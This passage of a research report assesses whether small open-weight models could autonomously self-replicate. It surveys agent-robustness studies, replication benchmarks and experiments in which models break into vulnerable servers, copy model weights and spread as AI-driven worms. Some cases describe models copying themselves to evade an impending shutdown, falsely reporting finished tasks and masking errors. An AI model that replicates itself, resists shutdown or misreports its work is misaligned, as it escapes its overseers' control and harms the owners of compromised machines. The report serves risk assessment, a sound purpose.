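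But AgentLM builds on Llama 2, a model from 2023, and newer students handle renaming better. Gu and colleagues trained four newer models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on AgentGym trajectories. Averaged over the ten AgentGym environments, renaming lowered these models' scores by 4 to 11 points after training and 1 to 3 points before it. Most of the drop came from a few environments, such as the science laboratory. Renaming can also hurt general models. GPT-5-mini's score in the AgentBench shop was about the same with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols.

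A specialist's scores can also vary widely from one change to the next. Agent-FLAN had a higher average than Llama 3 8B Instruct across the five changes to the household game, but its scores ranged from 1.5% to 52.2%, while Llama's stayed between 17.9% and 24.6%.

### New rules and new tasks

Renaming a tool is a fairly gentle test, because the tool still does the same job. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also changed what the tools did, when the tools failed and what the whole task was about. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, to look up places, distances and ticket prices in a made-up database. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where they changed three tools one at a time, the figure is the average of the three results.

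| Change after training | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Random labels replace tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A familiar name now belongs to a different function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| A tool returns an error that names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| The tools must run in the opposite order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
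| Medical registration replaces place look-ups | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both specialists beat the untrained model in every row, so their training still helped even when much of it no longer applied. The imitation-trained agent lost far more performance than the other specialist in most rows, and it often didn't use the information in error messages. When an error showed that a tool now required a different setting, for example, the agent invented an explanation and moved on. When a necessary tool had failed permanently, the agent reported in 0.2% of cases that it couldn't finish, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. Reversing the order of the tools hurt both specialists badly, which suggests that each had partly memorised a sequence.

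The medical task was a mild test, like Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar question sets, because it kept the original task's structure and replaced each old tool with one new one. When Fu and colleagues tried games with different rules, the specialist, Agent-FLAN, lost its advantage. It solved 1.1% of tasks in a simulated science laboratory and 25.0% in a grid-world game called BabyAI, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 7.8% and 45.5%. In one laboratory run, Agent-FLAN looked for drawers and countertops, which exist in the household game but not in the laboratory.

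This comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialist. Agent-FLAN started from the base version of Llama 3, while the general model had also received Meta's extensive instruction training. Some of the difference may therefore come from abilities that Agent-FLAN never had.

### Recovering from errors

Errors are easier to handle when the tool reports them. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool failures into agents' work on a private copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Written advice on recovery helped GPT-4o mini, an older small model, but the stronger general models completed every recoverable case without it.

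An agent's own mistakes often produce no error message. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs from six agents operating desktop computers, and traced each failure to the first mistake the agent never undid. Typical mistakes included taking records from the wrong year and misreading a quantity before placing an order. In 78% of cases the mistake became visible only three or more steps later, and the median delay was 17 steps.

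The researchers then restarted agents from up to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the mistakes from any of these points, and the best success rate within three attempts was 25.5%. The agents included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this weakness isn't limited to specialists. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs. The test is harder than everyday work, though, because it excludes every mistake that an agent caught and fixed the first time.

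Training on examples of recovery helped a model recover from mistakes a good deal better. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is slightly too large to count as small here, on 8,600 runs that began with a real mistake and ended with a verified repair. The share of mistakes it detected on new cases rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. When it took over soon after one of Kimi-K3's mistakes, it recovered more often than Kimi-K3 did. Fairly small models therefore seem able to learn to recover from examples, though nobody has yet trained one to do so reliably.

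### What narrow training removes

A specialist can also become worse at tasks it could do before. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on tool use lowered a model's average on three general benchmarks from 81.1 to 74.8. A modified training loss preserved more general ability but gave a slightly lower score on tool use.

The losses can be much larger and can affect closely related skills. Gu and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-14B's score in the AgentGym shop from 9.6 to 88.9 and in the science laboratory from 54.6 to 81.2. But the model's score fell from 100 to 32 on a maze task and the word game Wordle. Its average over all ten environments fell from 64.8 to 61.6, so the losses outweighed the gains. PIPer's decline on terminal tasks is a smaller loss of the same kind.

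A model may retain an ability that no longer shows in its test scores. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined Goedel Prover, a specialist that writes mathematical proofs in the Lean proof language. Its training had reduced its accuracy on a general tool-use test from 89.4% to almost zero. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples of tool use in Lean brought broad improvements, including with tools unrelated to Lean. A specialist's low general scores may therefore not mean it is safe, because a little further training might restore the missing abilities.

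Narrow training does not always reduce general ability. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on search tasks improved general knowledge somewhat. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on agent tasks raised some general scores and lowered others. The losses were smallest when the training data came from a more varied set of simulated interactions.

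Forgetting may even affect the skill that the training is meant to build. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved 100 versions of a 3-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on search questions. Even the best version failed some questions that another version had answered correctly, and the number of such questions grew as training went on. Part of this is probably luck, since 100 versions have 100 chances to get a hard question right.

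### What broader training restores, and what it costs

The usual explanation for these results is that specialists are brittle because their training data is too clean and uniform. Fu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o invent many different game worlds and play through them, making mistakes and correcting them. Their 8-billion-parameter student, AgentRefine, was trained only on the correct turns, with the mistakes left in its context. It averaged 49.3% across the five changes to the household game, slightly above its 44.8% on the original version. It solved 14.4% of the laboratory tasks, compared with Agent-FLAN's 1.1%.

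The corrections seem to matter as well as the variety. In a smaller experiment, removing the mistakes and corrections from the data barely changed the household score (from 48.5% to 49.3%) but cut the score on a set of planning puzzles from 21.7% to 11.7%. Training the student to write the mistakes as well lowered scores everywhere except in one text-adventure game, where the score didn't change. So Pi and colleagues' finding that failed runs can help may not hold for every kind of failure.

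Lv and colleagues altered about 30% of their imitation data, adding unexpected replies, reworded tool names and tasks with no solution. Training on this data reduced the agent's loss when a familiar tool name belonged to a different function, from about half its normal score to about 4%. Raising the altered share from 20% to 30% improved every result, but raising it to 40% made them all slightly worse.

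Training on each kind of alteration mostly fixed only the problem it targeted. Practice with unexpected replies taught the agent to follow redirections, but it still admitted failure on only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Practice with impossible tasks raised that figure to 99.2% but left the agent nearly as bad as before at following redirections. Developers would therefore have to anticipate which kinds of surprises an agent will face, which is difficult when it works on strangers' computers.

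Lv and colleagues got a more robust agent from reinforcement learning than from imitation, but reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent performance from dropping when tools or tasks change. Tajdini and colleagues tested models with distracting additions to the tool list, typing errors in the request, or a cheaper equivalent of the right tool. Reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score under normal conditions from 63.7% to 73.3%, but the changes then lowered its score by 32.7 points, compared with 29.8 before training.

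The paper's method shows the model the same tools under two sets of labels and penalises it for choosing differently. Together with neutral labels in place of the original tool names, this reduced the loss to 18.8 points and raised the normal score slightly to 74.9%. Using a newer starting model made a bigger difference. Qwen3.5, with 4 billion parameters, lost only 8.4 points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.2 with the paper's method. But on longer customer-service tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning still scored higher, with or without the changes.

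Specialists can thus become robust to superficial changes with little loss of performance on their original task. Learning to handle different tasks lowers that performance more. AgentRefine scored 44.8% on the original household game, 22 points below Agent-FLAN, because it had trained on many invented worlds while Agent-FLAN had trained on that game. A developer with a fixed amount of data has to choose between training for varied tasks and training for a particular one.

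In principle, a fixed number of parameters forces a similar choice, since each new environment adds facts and procedures to store. These experiments don't show that small models have reached that limit. When Fu and colleagues repeated their experiments with 70-billion-parameter models, the general model solved 42.2% of laboratory tasks, AgentRefine 17.7% and Agent-FLAN 5.5%. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain such wide gaps between models that large, so the training data is probably a bigger cause.

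Broader training also makes a model less specialized. After learning to repair mistakes, Hu and colleagues' model improved from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a separate benchmark where it started each task from scratch, so it had become better at using computers in general. A small model trained broadly enough to cope with unfamiliar computers would probably also do well on general tests of agents, even if it remained poor at history or medicine.

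## Which skills replication requires, and how narrow they are

How broadly a replication specialist would have to be trained depends on what replication involves. Evaluators have mostly divided replication into parts and tested each separately, because the whole process is hard to stage realistically.

### METR's task set and threat model

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, made one of the earliest divisions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted a system as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

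- make money
- turn money or other resources into computing power
- install its own parameters and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

The definition doesn't require a system to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a model's parameters had leaked or been stolen and others could fine-tune them freely. Others can do the same with an open-weight model from the day of its release.

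They worried mainly that thousands or millions of copies running for years could buy more computing power, fine-tune themselves, or commit simple crimes such as blackmail on a very large scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR's work from 2024, argues that most of the dangerous abilities amplify existing risks, while replication could put a system beyond human control. Monitoring a company's service or shutting down its servers would no longer stop the system.

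Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system, and the other successes were a phone call through an online service and simple web look-ups. No agent completed any of the remaining eight tasks, which included installing an open-source language model on a rented server and making sure an agent restarts after a crash.

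The failures on the restart task were ordinary mistakes. Two agents wrote a restart schedule but never started the program that reads it. A third issued a command that would have shut down its own harness if the harness had been running on that machine. So even routine parts of replication were too difficult for frontier models in 2023. The nginx run showed that small specialists can now do harmless work of similar difficulty.

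The researchers were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could also do most or all of the 12 tasks. This is reasonable for a general agent, but not for a specialist. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) treats only three of the 12 tasks as related to self-replication, and one of the others is to count the dogs in a picture. A small model could fail the dog-counting task and still copy itself.

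These skills may also come with general improvement. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version. The comparison is loose, because the pre-release agent could also work with less text at a time.

### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench by breaking successful replication into the steps it would require, then breaking those down further until they were small enough to test. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks in four domains, though the institute's pages give the number of individual tasks as both 65 and 86. The tasks ran in a sealed environment, with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

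| Domain | Example task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Good at using cloud services and cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at an identity check |
| Obtaining the model's parameters | Move them off a server protected by security of varying strength | Success against simple security, but not against more realistic defences |
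| Replicating onto computers | Set up working copies on several machines, where each copy can do the same | Weak |
| Persisting | Maintain control of a network of machines | Weak, with few robust and lasting set-ups |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. A model can reach that level by succeeding in about 7% of attempts.

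AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives later results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought these models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a model would have to complete several in a row without being noticed. The summer 2025 models are now more than a year old, so today's frontier models would probably score higher.

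In the later tests, models still generally did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. This is unfavourable for a small open-weight model on household devices, which can't avoid those last two tasks. It doesn't have to pass an identity check or extract its parameters from a protected server, but it also has no use for a cloud account, which the frontier models were good at obtaining.

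The institute reasons that a model which fails these tasks probably can't replicate. This holds for the route to replication that the benchmark assumes, but if a specialist can skip a task, failing it isn't evidence that the specialist can't replicate.

The scores also partly reflect the models' willingness to do the tasks. Some models reported finishing a task without doing anything, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. Trained refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because basic techniques can remove them cheaply, according to AISI.

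### SOCK

*SOCK* grades replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Stops when the original process stops |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Continues in the background |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring container or virtual machine | Restarts on a schedule |
| 3 | Transfers itself to a remote machine | Becomes part of the operating system |
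| 4 | Spreads across a network | Reaches the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies on many systems | Survives beneath the operating system |

The benchmark has five tasks, none above level 2 for replication or persistence. Eight models attempted each task once and succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts (65%). They reached level 2 on both scales, the highest level the benchmark tests.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 completed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models completed two each. GPT-5 is unlikely to have been so much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, at simple work with files and processes. Refusals may explain part of the difference, but *SOCK* doesn't report them separately. The benchmark's combined score, which also rewards speed and economy, is even harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 52.76, although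 Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed five.

The test containers had about 1 gigabyte of disk space, too little for even a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, so the agents copied their programs but not the models those programs rely on. *SOCK* also does not test earning money or buying computing power, so its 65% applies to the easiest and most repetitive part of replication.

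### Which parts are narrow

How narrow a part is depends largely on how much the situation varies and whether anyone responds to the agent's actions. The table applies these two criteria to the parts above and to gaining access to other people's machines, which a replicator would need to do if it didn't pay for computing power.

| Part | How much situations vary | Can a program check success? | Does anyone respond? | Would a small open-weight model on household devices need it? |
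|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | Little | Yes, at once | No | Yes |
| Restarting after a shutdown | Somewhat | Yes, quickly | No | Yes |
| Getting a model running on a new machine | A lot | Yes, quickly | No | Yes |
| Renting computing power | Somewhat | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | No |
| Gaining access to machines | A lot | Yes | Yes, as owners and manufacturers fix weaknesses | Yes |
| Taking a model from a protected server | A lot | Yes | Yes | No |
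| Earning money | A lot | Slowly | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Passing identity checks | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outlasting defenders | A lot | Only after weeks or months | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows resemble the harmless tasks at which small specialists have improved most. Developers can generate many examples and check them automatically. The steps for getting a model running vary far more from machine to machine than those for copying a file, but the software stays the same and the number of common hardware types is limited. Anthropic found that a small model could complete this setup on eight of nine types, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*.

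Earning money and outlasting defenders are different because they involve people who adapt. When a bank notices a pattern of fraud, it changes its checks, and the old trajectories then demonstrate a method that no longer works. A run also has to last for weeks before anyone can tell whether the agent persisted, so training data on persistence would be scarce.

Tests of persistence usually replace human defenders with something simpler. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, includes a scenario in which an automatic process periodically shuts down services to free up resources. An agent can learn to cope with this process because it always does the same thing, whereas a security team that has studied the agent will try something new.

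### What a conventional worm already does

A computer worm can copy itself from machine to machine over a network without a language model. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Once a worm is spreading, infecting each additional machine costs the attacker almost nothing.

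If replication is so repetitive that a small model can learn it from recorded runs, an ordinary program can probably do it too, which is a serious objection to the idea of a small replication specialist. The program would be far smaller than a model with several gigabytes of parameters, would run on devices that can't hold a useful model, and wouldn't get stuck in loops. The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models could already write self-propagating programs, so training a student model for purely routine replication would be unnecessary.

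A worm's author has to choose in advance which software flaws the worm will use to get into other machines. Guan and colleagues point out that fixing that limited set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. An agent that can reason about each machine could try another approach when one fails.

Worms have done great damage despite this weakness. WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw that had been fixed months earlier, but many computer owners hadn't installed the fix. When owners are that slow, a program that can't adapt can still spread very widely.

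An AI system also has to do more than a worm to replicate. A worm only has to get a small program running on each new machine, while a model needs several gigabytes of parameters, suitable software and enough memory, on hardware that may differ from the last machine's. Meeting those needs is a software set-up problem, and models still fail at many such problems. A fixed script is therefore less likely to be enough to copy a model than to copy a worm.

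### Where narrow training falls short

If replication requires adaptation, a narrow specialist is less likely to manage it. In the experiments on changed tools and tasks, the broader training that helped agents cope also tended to make them more general.

A specialist has much better prospects of adapting to differences between devices than to an environment that changes in response to what it does. Household devices differ in processor, memory and installed software, but they don't react to an agent, so developers could collect training examples covering most of the common types. Lv and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training works when it includes the relevant variation.

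Defenders will respond in some ways that nobody has recorded, and a student's parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it. The student can still read new information while it works, which helps when a fact has changed, such as the name of a package. It helps less when the student has to work out that a familiar approach has stopped working, which a general ability to reason would let it do.

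### Scripts for routine steps, a model for surprises

A replicator could also use scripts for the routine steps and a model for whatever the scripts can't handle. In the nginx run, a script could have issued the installation command, and the model would have had to handle only the four errors.

Using scripts for part of a task reduces the number of decisions the model has to get right. If a model made only five decisions in a long task and got each right 80% of the time, and scripts did the rest perfectly, about a third of runs would succeed ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). With the same success rate per decision, the model would almost never finish a fifty-step task by itself.

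Guan and colleagues provide some support for this arrangement. Earlier evaluations had found that models that fit on a single graphics card were too weak to be a serious threat. The researchers hypothesize that these models make good enough decisions but lack knowledge, and they report that a well-designed harness compensates to a surprising degree by supplying the relevant information. This agrees with the evidence that small models are limited more by a lack of facts than by a lack of skill.

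However, the decisions that scripts leave to the model are the hard ones. A script fails when a machine differs from what the script's author expected, so the model would work almost entirely on unusual cases. It would need many training examples of diagnosis and repair. With good scripts, the model could be smaller and know less, but it would still have to be a competent troubleshooter, and troubleshooting is one of the broader skills in computing.

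### How reliable a replicator has to be

An agent doesn't have to replicate reliably in order to spread. Epidemiologists describe spread by the reproduction number, $R$, which *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies to AI agents as the average number of others that one infected agent goes on to infect. For a replicating model, it is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before something removes it:

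$$R = a \times p \times c$$

Here $a$ is the average number of attempts before removal, $p$ is the chance an attempt succeeds, and $c$ is the number of working copies a success produces. The population tends to grow if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose a copy gets five attempts and each success produces one new copy. $R$ is then $5 \times 0.22 = 1.1$ at a 22% success rate and 0.5 at 10%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many attempts a real replicator would get.

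Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive the same threshold from a model of population growth. In each interval of length $\tau$, every member of a population of size $N$ makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability $q$ and then adds $\kappa$ members on average. A fraction $\mu$ of the existing members is lost. The population then changes according to

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu),$$

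so it grows only if $q$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. If a fifth of the members are lost per interval and a success adds one, the threshold is 20%.

The table shows $R$ for other values, with one working copy per success.

| Attempts before removal | 7% success | 10% success | 22% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |

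If each copy of a model gets five attempts to replicate, the model spreads when more than 20% of attempts succeed, because each copy then produces more than one new copy on average. A specialist that succeeds 22% of the time would spread, as would a frontier agent that succeeds 80% of the time, so a small specialist may need much less than frontier reliability. In tests of whole replication chains on vulnerable machines, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports success rates between 6% and 33% for open-weight models, some below the 20% threshold and some above it.

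Poor reliability still slows growth. At $R = 1.1$, a population takes about seven generations to double, which gives defenders time to act, while at $R = 4$ it quadruples in one. Small setbacks can also push a weak replicator's $R$ below 1, so that its population shrinks. If its failures alert owners and get it removed after three attempts instead of five, a 22% success rate gives an $R$ of only 0.66. If a quarter of its copies run but can't replicate in turn, $R$ falls from 1.1 to 0.83.

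Chance can also end the process early. If every copy gets exactly five independent attempts at 22%, a chain that starts from a single copy dies out about 78% of the time, even though each copy produces more than one new copy on average. Starting with ten copies reduces that to about 9%. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few agents did most of the spreading. For the same average, this unevenness makes early extinction more likely because most copies produce nothing.

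Success rates can also change as a population spreads. In the same study, $R$ fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce. A replicating model would probably spread to the easiest machines first and then face harder ones. A conventional worm can start with a high $R$, but a single software fix may reduce its chance of success to nearly zero on every machine that installs it. The ability to adapt might therefore matter less for the first wave of spread than for keeping $R$ above 1 once defenders respond, which is also where narrow training is weakest.

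Crawley and Tanaka add that cooperating copies might succeed more often as their number grows. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to sustain their population, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the population removes only about 2% of the remaining failures. But a population of more than about 463 would pass the 20% threshold and grow without any individual agent improving, which tests on a few agents would miss.

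They present this as a toy theory, and it doesn't establish whether any current system is near such a threshold. Their model also assumes that the share of copies lost stays constant as the population grows, although a larger population may be easier to detect. Small specialists would be cheap to run in large numbers, but they would also have to learn to cooperate.

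## Tests of replication by small and mid-sized models

RepliBench and SOCK mostly test replication one part at a time, so they leave open how often a whole attempt would succeed. Between December 2024 and October 2026, four research groups came closer to an answer by having language models set up working copies of a model. In three of the four projects, the agents also had to spread to other machines.

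All four groups used general-purpose models, so their results show how capable a replication specialist would be before its specialist training, but not how much that training would add. Some of the best headline figures are also easy to misread because they come from very large models that installed a different model instead of copying themselves.

### Fudan University: access already granted

The first results came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion), a harness for operating a computer and told each to replicate. In ten trials each, Llama produced a separate, working copy five times and Qwen nine times.

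In one version of the task, the model had to detect that a shutdown was coming and copy itself first. In another, it also had to program its copy to make further copies. The models usually began by examining the computer to work out how they were running, then wrote a plan and carried it out. When they ran into missing files or software conflicts, they often stopped the conflicting programs, restarted the system or searched it for useful information.

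Even at 4 bits per parameter, the two models need 35 and 36 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any gaming graphics card has. The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems in 2025 and reported that 11 could replicate, including one with 14 billion parameters. That model needs 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it could run on a good gaming PC. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of its attempts, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

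The usual objection is that the task was trivial because the Fudan models already had access to the place where the copy would go and, unlike a worm, didn't have to break into anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the 2024 study, points out that the system didn't meet METR's broader threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. But it accepts that the system copied its parameters and harness, and adapted its strategy when it ran into errors.

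The objection is right about the danger, but it slightly understates the difficulty of the task. Llama wouldn't have failed half the time if the task had required only a copy command. The Fudan tests seem to have measured ordinary troubleshooting on a computer the model already controlled, which at least one fairly small model could do some of the time by 2025.

### Palisade: breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, required the agent to break into the other machine by itself. Its tests, published in May 2026, targeted a server running a web application with one planted weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, use it to take control of the server, transfer a model and a harness, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments and didn't fine-tune any model for replication.

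The table shows how far the agents got on the first server. Palisade excluded runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Transferred the model | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
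| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the only model in the table that counts as small here. It scored 33%, the same as GPT-5.4, which was a frontier model at the time. But one model had 48 runs and the other had 36, so either true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

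Qwen3.6-27B also beat Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is more than four times as large but a generation older. The larger model took control of the server slightly more often but fell behind at the next step. Each open-weight model ran as a pair of agents, and the first had to start the second to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B managed this in 27 of the 28 runs that got that far, and the larger model in 15 of 30. The two models also used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Palisade found that later failures usually happened because an agent ran out of room for text or a file transfer timed out. Smaller models transfer faster, so some of Qwen3.6-27B's advantage may have come from its size.

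Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but usually failed to transfer the model. Opus 4.5 usually transferred it but rarely got it to respond to prompts. Opus 4.6 did both in most runs. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The whole gain came from getting better at transferring a model to another machine and running it there, which is ordinary software work.

Claude and GPT couldn't copy themselves because outside researchers don't have their parameters, so both installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The copies that Opus 4.6 made were therefore much weaker than Opus 4.6, and the next generation would have had to be made by Qwen, which succeeded 19% of the time.

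Qwen3.6-27B took control less often than Opus 4.6, and when it did, it produced a working copy in 57% of cases, compared with 83% for Opus 4.6. Its overall rate would have been about 55% if it had matched Opus 4.6 only at taking control, and about 48% if it had matched it only at the later steps. Once Qwen3.6-27B had started its second agent, it transferred the model every time, and all 11 remaining failures came when it tried to get the model running. Getting the model running is the part of replication most like the set-up tasks at which small specialists have improved.

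Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. When a copy made by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked a second server, 9% of runs succeeded, and the rate fell to 6% for a third server. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. It had one instruction at the start and no human help, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The demonstration shows that a 27-billion-parameter model can complete such a chain, but one run is too little evidence to estimate how often it would. If each step succeeded independently a third of the time, about 4% of chains would complete all three.

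### How soft the targets were

Palisade acknowledges that its servers were easy targets. Each had a single, simple weakness and none of the protective software a company would normally use. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine inside the web application, which real applications rarely do. The instructions named the target, so the agent never had to search for one. Real servers with suitable graphics cards are still uncommon, and Palisade thinks finding a reachable, vulnerable one would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

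Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports his view that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for each new copy would be very conspicuous. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached".

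Palisade's main reply is that the trend matters more than the present limits. Its paper adds that a single warning sign of replication is harder to define because moving large models is routine wherever people run them, and the agents used several transfer methods. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant found that a typical company needs ten days to detect an intrusion.

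O'Reilly's point about size holds for the 122-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, but it is much weaker for small models. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and a 9-billion-parameter model is roughly as large as a high-definition film. His criticism of the targets applies to models of any size, and none of Palisade's results counters it.

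### Guan and colleagues: a week on a vulnerable network

A month later, Guan and colleagues published a test on a whole network. They built 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and planted at least one weakness in each. They released an AI-driven worm from a single machine and let it run for seven days without human help. Over 15 such runs, the worm on average correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started new copies on 20.4. Its copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

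The worm could edit its own program, so besides checking its logs, the researchers probed each machine directly to confirm that a new copy was running.

The model was released with open weights in 2025, and Guan and colleagues state that they didn't fine-tune it. It fits on one data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold more than 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so it may be well above the 30-billion-parameter limit for a small model.

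The figure of 20.4 machines also counts copies of the worm's program, most of which had no model of their own. Of the 33 machines, 28 represented computers without a suitable graphics card, and in the main experiment all copies sent their requests to a shared pool of cards run by the researchers. Copies without their own model would stop working if they lost every machine that ran it. Guan and colleagues tested full replication separately, on machines with real graphics cards, and the worm installed and launched both program and model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. That is probably the better figure to compare with Palisade's, although it covers only what happens after the worm has taken control.

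Replicating only the program succeeded on 88% of the machines the worm controlled, but the agent had a lot of help. It had kept making errors when setting up the software it needed, so the researchers built tools for the routine steps. The model handled failed installations, caused for example by a missing permission or a library in an unexpected place. This is the combination of scripts and troubleshooter described earlier.

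Repeated attempts also helped the worm. A single attempt to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later with a new line of reasoning. Failed attempts did little to hinder the worm because nobody was defending the network, which had no antivirus software or active firewall and let every machine reach every other. Guan and colleagues note that the test therefore doesn't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or survive once defenders noticed it.

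The worm needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. A conventional worm that repeats a fixed attack can spread far faster. The delay gives defenders time, though Guan and colleagues expect it to shrink as hardware and models improve.

### Anthropic: setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Zhou and Freeman asked whether replication could work on household devices. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models. They published their results on 12 October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

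Their most relevant result for a small specialist is the set-up test mentioned earlier, in which Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware included Apple computers, Nvidia's small Jetson boards, a PC with a gaming graphics card and one of Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The Palisade and Guan experiments used much more uniform hardware.

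The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of nearly the same size, rather than a copy of itself. Copying itself should be about as difficult, but a newer model can need newer software, which may not be available for every device.

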